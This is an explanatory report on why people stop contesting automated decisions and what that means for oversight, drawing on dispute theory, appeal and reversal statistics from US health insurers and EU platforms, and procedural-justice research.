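# Why people stop contesting automated decisions, and what that does to oversight

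## What is contesting an automated decision, and how can oversight depend on it?

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes about a person by applying fixed rules or a statistical model to data about them. Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks, insurers and social media platforms use such programs, sometimes with an official who signs off the result. A decision that refuses, removes, reduces or penalises something is an adverse decision, and the person it concerns is the decision subject. Contesting a decision means arguing, by any route, that it is wrong and should change. An appeal is a formal request for review of one particular decision.

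Appeals protect the people who make them. In many systems, they are also one way the operator or a regulator learns that the program makes mistakes. This works only to the extent that people who receive wrong decisions object, and many things can stop them from objecting.

### From an error to its correction

In an invented case, a city pays a housing allowance that depends on the income of everyone living at an address, and a program recalculates it each month from the population register. When somebody moves abroad, the register wrongly keeps the old address on file until the end of the year. Ines has a lodger who leaves for Portugal in March. In April the program still counts his wages, and her allowance drops by 140 euros.

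Several things have to happen before anyone corrects this mistake. Ines has to learn of the cut, by opening a letter or noticing her bank balance. She then has to suspect that the new figure is wrong, hold the office responsible and file an appeal before the deadline. A reviewer has to check where the lodger lives, since rerunning the calculation on the same data would give the same answer. To help anyone besides Ines, the reviewer also has to tell the people who maintain the program, and they have to trace the fault to the register, fix it and look for other tenants whose lodgers have emigrated.

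In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) asked how an injury turns into a legal dispute, and why it usually doesn't. They called the early steps naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been harmful. In their example, shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when they stopped accepting this as normal. Blaming is attributing the injury to somebody's fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is telling the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party rejects the claim, even in part, there is a dispute. A delay that the claimant reads as resistance counts as a rejection.

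The scheme fits an adverse decision with one adjustment. The shipyard worker did not know that he was ill, whereas Ines can see that she is 140 euros short. But she may not realize that the loss is a mistake, especially if the letter gives a total without listing the incomes behind it.

The process can fail at any later step. Felstiner and his co-authors note that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to voice a grievance about it. Ines may well assume that she forgot to send in a form. Or she may blame the office but complain only to her sister, so the office never hears of it. An adviser may persuade her that the sum is too small to fight over. The reviewer may uphold the cut, or reverse it without telling anyone.

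Most of the loss happens early, according to Felstiner and colleagues, and only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes. They compare a theory of disputing built on courts and tribunals to a theory of politics built on voting patterns, when most people do not vote in most elections. The studies they cite for this date from 1977 and do not concern automated decisions, so the size of the loss may be quite different here. But their reason for studying what happens before a formal dispute still applies. They also suspected that waiving court fees and funding lawyers could widen inequality, because these reforms help people who have already named, blamed and decided to claim, and most of the inequality may arise before that stage. Olesen and Hammerslev (2021), in *Naming, blaming, claiming*, interviewed the three scholars forty years later and judged the framework still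 highly relevant.

### A remedy and a signal

Suppose Ines gets as far as a reviewer, who restores her 140 euros and closes the file. She has her remedy, but next month the program makes the same mistake about every other tenant in her position. If the reviewer had passed the case on, her appeal would also have served as an error signal, meaning information that reaches an overseer and shows that a decision was wrong. An appeal can also serve as an error signal without bringing a remedy. The office might dismiss Ines's appeal for being a week late, while a clerk who reads it notices the problem with the register.

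Discussion of the right to contest tends to focus on the remedy. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework, which made "contestability" a principle in its own right. Although the submitters disagreed about what the word meant, they agreed that it was about protecting individuals.

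Legal procedure can also turn a general complaint into an individual one. Felstiner and his co-authors observe that some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award money for unintentional harms, so a demand for safety becomes a payment to one person. In their other example, a woman in Chicago whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop won damages, which settled only her own claim. The other cases came to light after she described hers on television, when hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories.

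### Recourse is something else

A refused applicant often gets advice on what to change about their situation to get a better decision in future. Researchers call this recourse. It is easy to confuse with contesting, but the difference matters a great deal for oversight. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain it with a loan. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct and wants to know what to change so that she can both get the loan and repay it, while one who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid the loan all along.

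Their definitions also specify what "wrong" means. Say the lender approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. Let p(x) be the true probability for an applicant with accurate details x, and p̂(x̃) the model's estimate from the details on file. A refusal is *epistemically* incorrect if p(x) is above τ while p̂(x̃) is not. In that case, the lender's own rule would have approved the applicant if the data and model had been accurate. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if she would in fact have repaid, whatever the probabilities.

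In an invented example, a lender's threshold is 0.8. An applicant's accurate record would give 0.9, but her file contains a stranger's default, and the model returns 0.6. Recourse advice might be to pay off 3,000 euros of card debt. She does so, her estimate rises to 0.82, and half a year later she has her loan. The stranger's default is still on her file, and the lender has learned nothing about the fault that put it there. If she had contested the decision, she would have had to show that the default was not hers. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should lead a lender to reverse its decision: an incorrect detail like this one, disagreement about the applicant among equally well-supported models, and a neglected fact that would overturn the result.

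Now suppose an applicant's details are all accurate, her true probability is 0.75, and she would have repaid. The refusal is normatively wrong, but the lender accepted some mistakes of this kind when it chose the threshold. If she wins an appeal with new evidence about herself, she gets a remedy, but her success doesn't necessarily show a fault in the program. So even a successful appeal needs some interpretation before it can count as evidence about the system.

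### Fire alarms and police patrols

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the terms "police-patrol" and "fire-alarm" oversight in a 1984 article on how the United States Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, as McCubbins later restated it in *Abdication or Delegation?*, members of Congress go looking for misbehaviour. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for complaints. According to Magazinnik's lecture slides in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, patrols involve reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, while alarms involve giving citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

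Oversight of automated decisions can be audit-led, where someone checks a sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained, or complaint-led, where someone checks only after a complaint. If the city drew 200 of April's allowance cuts at random and verified who lived at each address, it would have a fair chance of finding the emigrated lodgers even if Ines never complained, provided there were enough of them. If the city relies on appeals, it will find them only if Ines or someone like her writes in.

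McCubbins and Schwartz were defending alarms. They argued that Congress, which seemed to neglect its agencies, had found a way to watch them with less effort. Legislators spend little time searching, the trouble that reaches them is trouble that constituents care about, and they can take credit for fixing it. These are good reasons for a politician but weaker ones for someone who wants to know how often a program errs. McCubbins himself remarks, about public comment on agency rules, that uneven participation does not hurt legislators politically, because scattered groups that stay away are unlikely to become an electoral force. That does not excuse a benefits office for overlooking people who stay away, since a tenant who doesn't appeal may have lost just as much money as one who does. The typical alarm-raisers also differ, because interest groups can have staff and lawyers, while most people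 subject to automated decisions get a letter and must handle it alone.

Later work on fire alarms has mostly been concerned with who pulls them and why. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it denies them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake, much as students dispute low grades and never high ones. Appeals therefore don't reveal errors in people's favour, however willing people are to appeal. Cameron and Gordon also describe an analysis of courts in which a higher court comes to ignore a judge who dissents too readily.

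In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) examined when an overseer can believe what it is told. Direct monitoring is costly, an agency may be reluctant to reveal what it knows, and an informed outsider may misreport to serve their own interests, so the overseer has to know something about its informants' motives. Lupia and McCubbins were concerned with informants who lie, but an overseer that relies on appeals would also need to know why some people don't appeal.

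### Four reasons for silence

Consider four of Ines's neighbours, all with emigrated lodgers and all with the same wrongful cut. None of them appeals.

One person reads the letter, assumes that a lodger counts until the end of the year, and thinks that is fair. This is acceptance, which means not contesting a decision because one thinks it is right or was fairly made. The second person is sure the office made a mistake but gives up out of resignation, because they expect to lose or think the phone calls and forms would take more effort than the money is worth. The third never saw the letter, or saw it and didn't know that an appeal was possible. The fourth knows about the cut and wants to contest it, but the office has no procedure for doing so.

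All four cases appear in the appeal count as decisions without an appeal, but they call for different responses. The neighbour who never saw the letter needs better notice, and the one with no appeal procedure needs the office to create one. Neither change would do much for the neighbour who expects to lose. The neighbour who accepts the cut is perhaps the most awkward case for an overseer, because the acceptance is sincere and is evidence of how the decision looked to that neighbour, but the decision is still wrong.

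Some people are never told about a decision or given a way to contest it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, on American state governments that used algorithms to make decisions about people. These governments failed to tell people that a decision existed, explained it poorly, or gave too little information about how to appeal. Lyons and colleagues also cite researcher Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation, some of it automated and some human. Some platforms had no review process. Where one existed, users often got no instructions for starting an appeal, and some who filed one complained that they got no answer.

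Asking people directly why they kept quiet can help an overseer, within limits. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* notes that surveys cannot capture injuries nobody perceived, and suggests that memory is likely to be least reliable among people who "lumped" a dispute, meaning they put up with it. Asking the question can also change what it measures. Felstiner and his co-authors raise this problem about asking shipyard workers for their symptoms, and the same applies to a tenant who first wonders about her allowance when an interviewer mentions it.

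### Citizens as quality controllers

In Finland, the tax administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, already automate decisions. Two researchers, Esko and Riikka Koulu, read all the statements that authorities and others submitted while the government was drafting general legislation on the practice. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* reports their conclusions. The citizen's point of view was "conspicuously absent" from the statements. They reflected the notion that citizens were not really expected to understand the technology, even though the system relies on them to notice when it fails.

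If the legal system works as it should, according to the article, "people complain about decisions that are wrong", and their complaints bring the problems to light. But fewer and fewer people may complain as information systems grow more complex, which would leave the legal system "toothless". People who don't understand how an authority reached a decision have trouble knowing when to object to it. The article adds that people tend to assume computers are correct and objective, so they may need more provocation before they dispute, say, a tax decision made by an algorithm.

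Finland's bill, as Hirvonen (2022) summarised it, allowed authorities to automate a decision only if people could appeal it for free. It also required the decision to state that it was automated, and barred authorities from automating their handling of official appeals. These rules address the problem of the neighbour who has no procedure, and partly help the one who doesn't know what happened. They do less for someone who reads the whole letter and cannot tell that the figure is wrong. That problem can arise even without an inscrutable statistical model. The program that cut Ines's allowance followed its rules perfectly, and the bill covered only rule-based automation.

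Still, Esko and Koulu describe only a risk. They studied consultation statements, from which we can learn what officials expected of citizens but not whether Finns complain less than they used to. Answering that would require counts of decisions and appeals.

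## How often do people appeal, and how often do they win?

Calculating an appeal rate requires counts of both adverse decisions and appeals, and few operators publish both. American health insurers are an exception because federal rules require some of them to report both numbers, which KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiles. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026) covers decisions on prior authorisation, which is an insurer's agreement, before a treatment, to pay for it. These decisions come from the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for those over 65. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (KFF, 2026) covers bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment, in plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where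 people buy their own insurance. For 2025, insurers also had to post some prior-authorisation percentages on their websites. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) gathers these for the largest companies, including those that run plans for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

Social media platforms in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge what a platform does to their posts and accounts, also publish figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) adds up the appeals since the Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* tallies the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

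| Domain | Year | Adverse decisions | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Known degree of automation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | AI reviews some requests; share not reported | KFF |
| Traditional Medicare (government-run), prior authorisation | Fiscal 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | Not reported | KFF |
| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims | 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | Automated claims systems, largely unknown to the public | KFF |
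| Medicare Advantage, standard prior-authorisation requests | 2025 | 12% of requests | Not published | 67% | Not reported | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care, same | 2025 | 14% of requests | Not published | 47% | Not reported | KFF |
| HealthCare.gov, same | 2025 | 18% of requests | Not published | 43% | Not reported | KFF |
| EU platforms, internal appeals | To early 2026 | No total given | Unknown (165 million appeals) | 30% | Mixed; split not given | European Commission |
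| Largest EU platforms, internal complaints | July to December 2025 | No total given | Unknown (45.3 million decided) | 39.1% | Mixed; split not given | Maynard |

Traditional Medicare, a government programme that makes the decisions itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services, and appeal and success rates vary widely among them. People appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. In January 2026, the programme began testing artificial intelligence in prior authorisation for some additional services in six states. Appeal figures from before the test would be a useful baseline, but KFF gives them only for 2022 because the official figures for 2023 and 2024 seem to include a wider set of reviews.

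### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and approved more than nine in ten. Of the 4.1 million denials, 73% were outright refusals and the rest were partial, such as approving ten therapy sessions out of fourteen. Based on the rates in the table, patients and their doctors got roughly 380,000 denials fully or partly overturned and did not appeal about 3.6 million.

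People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023. The reversal rate stayed above 80% throughout, so the extra appeals seem to have been about as strong as the earlier ones.

Insurers vary widely around these averages. In 2024, Kaiser's members and their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser also had the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%, and Centene had the highest, at 95.5%. Centene had denied 12.3% of requests, the second-highest share among the large insurers. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so some disagreements that would lead to a denial and an appeal elsewhere may get settled before anyone files a request.

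Even within the same companies, the reversal rate depends on the service. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests from June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from illness, injury or surgery. The 19 companies in the review refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests, and the companies reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

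The same 19 companies reversed denials for long-term care hospitals much less often, overturning 36% of those appealed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For inpatient rehabilitation the figure was 43%, with rates ranging from 14% to 86%, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (AHA). LeadingAge's *New OIG findings underscore barriers to SNF care in Medicare Advantage* explains that care providers had asked the inspector general to look at these services because analyses of all requests together did not reflect their experience.

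AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the inspector general's work flawed. According to Connole, it objected that the reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Such variation is a reason for insurers to check requests before paying, but it does less to explain why they reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that were appealed.

### HealthCare.gov and commercial plans

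People with HealthCare.gov plans rarely appeal denied claims, and they usually lose when they do. In 2024, their insurers received 451 million claims from in-network doctors, hospitals and other providers, and denied 19% of them. Members appealed at least 262,982 of those roughly 85 million denials, or about one in 320. KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but its published counts (165,863 upheld out of 262,982) give 63%.

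Someone who loses an internal appeal may have the right to an external one, which an independent reviewer decides. HealthCare.gov members filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the internal appeals they had lost. The public data are too incomplete to show how many they won. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that publishes the figures, withholds any count below ten, and external appeals are so few that many of the counts are missing. Because of the withheld counts, the totals for both kinds of appeal are minimums.

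Patients in Aetna's commercial plans in Texas appealed refusals of prior authorisation more than twice as often as Medicare Advantage members, but their internal appeals succeeded less than a third as often. Aetna has published figures for its plans in ten states and the District of Columbia, some for 2024 and some for 2025. According to BenefitsPRO's *Aetna pulls back the curtain on prior authorization data* (2026), it refused 5,217 requests in Texas. Patients appealed 1,387 of the refusals (27%), and Aetna reversed a quarter of those. Patients then took 338 cases to external reviewers, about a third of the internal appeals they had lost.

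### The 2025 disclosures

The reversal rate for Medicare Advantage appeals was 67% in 2025, down from 80.7% a year earlier, but the drop does not necessarily mean that insurers became stricter, because the two figures measure different things. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and only standard requests, leaving out urgent ones. KFF also averaged it differently, weighting each company's percentage by its number of members because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

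The choice of weighting matters when a large company has few appeals. Kaiser reversed only 40% of its appealed denials in 2025. If its members still appealed as rarely as in 2024, that 40% would have very little effect on an average weighted by appeals but a large effect on one weighted by members. This difference probably explains some of the apparent fall, but no one can work out how much from the published percentages.

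A percentage alone also doesn't show whether there were any appeals. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected every one or received none. The disclosures sometimes conflict, too. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) noted in April that UnitedHealthcare's website gave an approval rate of 95% for its Medicare Advantage plans. In KFF's August compilation, the parent company refused 17% of standard requests in the same market, so the two figures can't describe the same set of requests. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish counts and would standardise the denominators for their percentages.

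The companies also varied widely in how often they reversed denials on appeal. In Medicaid plans, UnitedHealth reversed 81% and CVS 22%. On HealthCare.gov, rates ranged from 16% at Health Care Service Corporation to 54% at Centene. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate Bloomberg News analysis of the disclosures from five large insurers, which found that patients who appealed won roughly half the time, and in some plans nine times out of ten. With rates this varied, few patients have the even odds suggested by Potter, a critic of the industry, who compares an appeal to a coin flip.

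Reversal rates may differ between markets partly because of what happens after an internal appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid or HealthCare.gov plans. The inspector general has suggested that this automatic check gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign of careful review, and a low one may mean that the insurer had less reason to reconsider its denials.

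### Platforms in the European Union

Users of online platforms have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, nearly 50 million. These numbers are far larger than those from health insurance, but the European Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, so the appeal rate can't be calculated from it. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions.

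For the second half of 2025, Maynard counted 45.3 million complaints that the largest platforms had decided, of which they upheld 17.7 million wholly or partly. This is the 39.1% in the table. It excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose the outcomes. Including them would make the overall rate 28% if Google had rejected them all and 56% if it had upheld them all. The way Google's undisclosed outcomes are treated can therefore change the rate by more than the difference between 30% and 39%.

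Trends are also hard to read. Platforms first filed reports in a common format in early 2026. Until then, file formats, labels and categories differed between services, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). What platforms count has also changed. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, but Global Dating Insights notes in *TikTok* that this total includes comments for the first time. Comparing appeals per removal with an earlier period would therefore mix the change in counting with any change in what users did.

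Users who lose an appeal to the platform, or who want an outside opinion, can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies handle comparatively few cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, has since grown quickly. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible, and had decided about 10,300 by the end of the period. Any success rate calculated from its figures depends on which of these totals is the denominator.

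For each eligible dispute, the centre asks the platform for the disputed post or video. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did this in 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions. In the 2,907 cases where it did see the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as wins for users would give a success rate of 88%. Platforms are not bound by the centre's decisions, and the centre still gets no consistent information on whether they carry them out, so neither figure is a reversal rate in the usual sense.

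The 59% also combines disputes over other people's posts with disputes over users' own posts and accounts. Many of the users wanted the platform to take down somebody else's post, and in those cases the centre disagreed with the platform 63% of the time. When people challenged the removal of their own posts, it disagreed in 52% of nearly 600 cases. For suspended accounts the rate was 35%, based on fewer than 150 cases, although suspensions made up 44% of the eligible disputes. In nearly all the other suspension disputes, the platforms failed to supply the material.

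### Why half of people say they appealed

People report appealing far more often than the HealthCare.gov rate of under 1% would suggest. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a survey from the second half of 2025, 21% of 4,589 privately insured adults said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of those said they had appealed, which, taken at face value, is around 160 times the HealthCare.gov rate.

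The survey counts people, though, while HealthCare.gov counts claims. One hospital stay can produce a dozen claims from the surgeon, the laboratory and others. If the insurer denies all twelve, and the patient remembers a single denial and appeals once, the survey counts one person who was denied and appealed, while the insurer's records show one appeal for twelve denials.

KFF's enrolment figures imply that about 14.6 million people had HealthCare.gov plans in 2025. The 85 million denied claims therefore average nearly six per member, but only one in five adults in the survey could recall even one denial in their family. Patients probably don't recognise most denied claims as denials. For example, the doctor's billing office may have sent the same bill twice, or misspelled a name and sent the bill again.

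The two sources also cover different kinds of denial. Of the people surveyed, 13% had been refused prior authorisation and 8% had been refused payment for care they had already received. The HealthCare.gov appeals concern only refusals to pay. If 8% of the 14.6 million members had such a refusal, and half of them appealed once, there would be nearly 600,000 appeals. Insurers reported at least 263,000. This rough calculation reduces the discrepancy from a factor of 160 to about two, though it uses rates from people who mostly have insurance through an employer.

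Some of the remaining difference may come from what people count as an "appeal". John, a man in his sixties who took part in one of the survey's focus groups, planned to appeal a refusal of physical therapy by asking his therapist to reword and resubmit the request. An insurer might well log that as a new request. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only one in ten insured adults who had any problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal, although those problems included much more than denials. Family members may also each report the same refusal, which would inflate the Commonwealth Fund's numbers when they are scaled up to a population.

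The two sources agree more closely on outcomes. A third of the survey respondents who challenged a refusal to pay said the insurer had reduced or cancelled what they owed, close to the 34% reversal rate on HealthCare.gov. Among those who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation, 30% got the care approved and another quarter got a different kind of care.

### Duplicates and missing documents

Insurers can reply that many denials involve no judgement about anyone's care. A duplicate of a bill the insurer has already paid counts as a denied claim, but the patient loses no money and has nothing to appeal. A claim with a missing code may need only a corrected form. The reasons HealthCare.gov insurers report for denials give this argument some support, although the largest category, at 36%, is "other". Administrative reasons, which include duplicates, missing information and late filing, make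 up 25% of the total, and findings that care was not medically necessary make up 5%.

We can't tell how many of the denials are duplicates, because insurers report them together with other administrative denials. One claim can also receive several denial reasons as it is processed. But duplicates and clerical denials can explain only part of the low appeal rate. Even if nine in ten of the 85 million denials were clerical matters that no patient would ever want to contest, appeals would amount to only about 3% of the remainder.

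Missing paperwork also makes successful appeals harder to interpret. KFF cautions that a reversal raises the question of whether the insurer should have approved the request at the start, but may also mean that the first request lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. If the doctor supplies that document on appeal, the insurer can approve the request without having misjudged the first one, but the patient gets the treatment late whoever was at fault. Potter reports that an executive at Duly Health and Care, a medical group in Illinois, told Bloomberg that about 60% of the cases it won on appeal involved administrative problems such as missing records or confusion over documentation. That is one practice's estimate, and either side could have caused the confusion.

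### What the counts leave out

Appeal records start with a logged denial, so they miss patients who give up before one. Shryock (2026), in *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?*, reports a patient survey in which most people who met a delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won. An insurer's statistics would show those who gave up after a denial only as denials without an appeal, and might not show those who gave up during a delay at all. Mary, another member of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, stopped going to the doctor about an unresolved problem because she expected another refusal, so there was no new request for her insurer to deny.

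Corrections made outside the appeal process are also missing from the figures. If a HealthCare.gov insurer refuses a claim and pays it after the provider resubmits it, the final figures do not count it as a denial, which makes denials look rarer than they were. If the provider files a new claim instead, the old one still counts as a denial even though the insurer has paid for the treatment, which makes denials look more common.

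The data also leave out whole groups of people. Most Americans under 65 get insurance through an employer, and most workers with such coverage are in plans that the employer funds itself, for which there is no public prior-authorisation data. The HealthCare.gov figures for 2024 cover only insurers still on the marketplace in 2026, so they omit 52 that had left or whose states had since set up their own marketplaces. Published figures can also change. Lo, Long and colleagues revised *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) in March 2026 because CMS had issued corrected data.

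The most serious omission for this report is that none of these sources separates denials made by a program from those made by a person, so none of the rates in the table can be read as an appeal rate for automated decisions. A bill before the US Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as artificial intelligence.

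More detailed reporting would help only if an overseer acted on it. CMS has collected denial and appeal counts from HealthCare.gov insurers for years, but according to KFF, the federal government has not yet used them to oversee the insurers.

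## What makes people accept an unfavourable decision as fair?

Medicare Advantage members and their doctors did not contest about 3.6 million denials in 2024. Some of those patients may have thought the decision was fair. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what makes people think so in work on procedural justice, which is how fair people find the process behind a decision, as distinct from its outcome. Their best-known finding is that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when the process seems fair. The early studies concerned judges, police officers and employers. Experiments with algorithmic decisions came decades later and only partly support the older findings.

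### Control, rules and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research by studying how people want to settle disputes. They distinguished two kinds of control, according to *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field (MacCoun, 2005). Decision control is the power to shape the outcome, and process control is the power to shape what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Two people who bargain have both. If they go to a mediator, they give up some process control but can still refuse the deal. In an idealised adversarial trial, the judge decides but the parties present their own cases. An idealised inquisitor both collects the evidence and decides, so the parties have neither kind of control.

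In an experiment published in 1975, Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, including mediation, a decision by a neutral investigator, and a decision by a neutral person who had heard an advocate for each side. The descriptions avoided words like "lawyer" or "judge" that would have suggested a real legal system. A strong majority picked the procedure with advocates as the fairest. Later researchers got the same result in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so the American students were probably not just choosing what was familiar. In Asian countries, people tend to divide their support between the procedure with advocates and mediation.

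Thibaut and Walker had a practical explanation. Someone who has to let a stranger decide can at least make sure the stranger hears the right facts, which improves the chance of a good outcome. The program that cut Ines's housing allowance did badly by this standard, because nobody asked her who lived at her address and she had no say in the result. An appeal would have given her some process control, but only after the decision.

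Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of criteria in 1980, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), sets out as six rules:

- Consistency: similar treatment across people and over time.
- Bias suppression: preventing favouritism and other outside influences.
- Accuracy: reaching decisions of objectively high quality.
- Correctability: opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions.
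- Representation: involving the people whom the decision affects.
- Ethicality: following general standards of fairness and morality.

A program can do well on some of these and badly on others. The one in Ines's city was consistent and showed no favouritism, but it used an outdated address and nobody was consulted. The right to appeal belongs under correctability, and people may value it even if they never use it.

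Tyler then looked at which criteria matter to people with recent experience of the authorities. In the spring of 1984, he interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had called the police, been to court, or been stopped by the police. Seven things contributed independently to their sense that the authorities had acted fairly: opportunities to correct errors, the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's side, the quality of the decision, and a lack of bias. Consistency, which four earlier studies had found to be the main criterion, was not one of the seven.

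Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind also came to doubt Thibaut and Walker's explanation. They argued that people read a procedure as evidence of how their group and its authorities regard them. People therefore notice whether the procedure is neutral, whether they can trust the person in charge, and whether that person treats them politely and with respect. On this view, people value having a voice even if it doesn't improve the result.

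The difference matters to anyone who relies on complaints. If Thibaut and Walker were right, people should lose interest in a hearing once they realise it can't change anything, but if Lind and Tyler were right, a courteous hearing may satisfy them anyway. MacCoun judges that Thibaut and Walker's control explanation has held up less well, although the effects they discovered have proved very robust.

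### How a fair procedure softens bad news

Researchers call this softening the fair-process effect. Tyler and his colleagues found that even defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied and thought better of the authorities when they saw the decision-makers as honest and unbiased. In 1996, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies and found that the procedure typically matters more to people when they rate the outcome as poor, and the outcome typically matters more when they rate the procedure as unfair.

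Lind and Kees van den Bos later suggested that people judge an outcome by the fairness of the procedure because they often can't tell whether the outcome itself is right. This explanation fits automated decisions rather well. In their experiments, voice mattered less, but usually still had some effect, when participants knew what others had received, already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. MacCoun adds that nobody knows how common these conditions are outside the laboratory.

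A tenant whose letter gives only a total is in much the same position as a participant who doesn't know the other outcomes. She has no independent figure to compare the total with, so she has to judge it mostly by her impression of the office.

People who know the right answer seem to care less about procedure. In a 2001 experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston, the fairness of the legal process affected how people evaluated a verdict when the case was ambiguous. When participants had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. It isn't clear how far this extends. MacCoun points out that people in a lawsuit presumably hold strong views about their own case, yet both winners and losers respond to how the court treats them.

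Researchers have also disputed whether perceived fairness leads people to respect an authority or the reverse. James Gibson argued in 1989 that people who already respect an authority may tend to see its procedures as fair. He used an American survey in which perceived fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.42 and legitimacy correlated with accepting policies at 0.15. The link between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05 and not significant. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that this is what one should expect if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, since 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. The numbers fit Tyler's theory, but they can't prove the direction of the effect, and MacCoun thinks it almost certainly runs both ways.

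### Experiments with algorithmic decisions

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied parts of a decision procedure separately. Its 267 participants read different versions of a story about Kim, a fictional loan applicant whom a bank's system turns down within hours. Some versions explained how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to an approval. In some, an employee checked any case in which the system was unsure. Kim either had no way to contest the refusal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a human reviewer for a new decision.

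Being able to contest the refusal made the procedure seem fairer, and accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.14). Explanations had an effect size of 0.22 on how fair participants found the information Kim received. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect, and the two kinds of appeal made the procedure seem about equally fair.

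Appeals look less impressive when the questions behind the procedural rating are considered separately. Most of the improvement came from the question about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which people unsurprisingly answered more positively after reading that Kim could appeal. The average rating for whether Kim had a voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, on a scale from −3 to 3. It rose to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal, so participants still tended to think that Kim had no real voice. They were even more negative about Kim's influence over the outcome.

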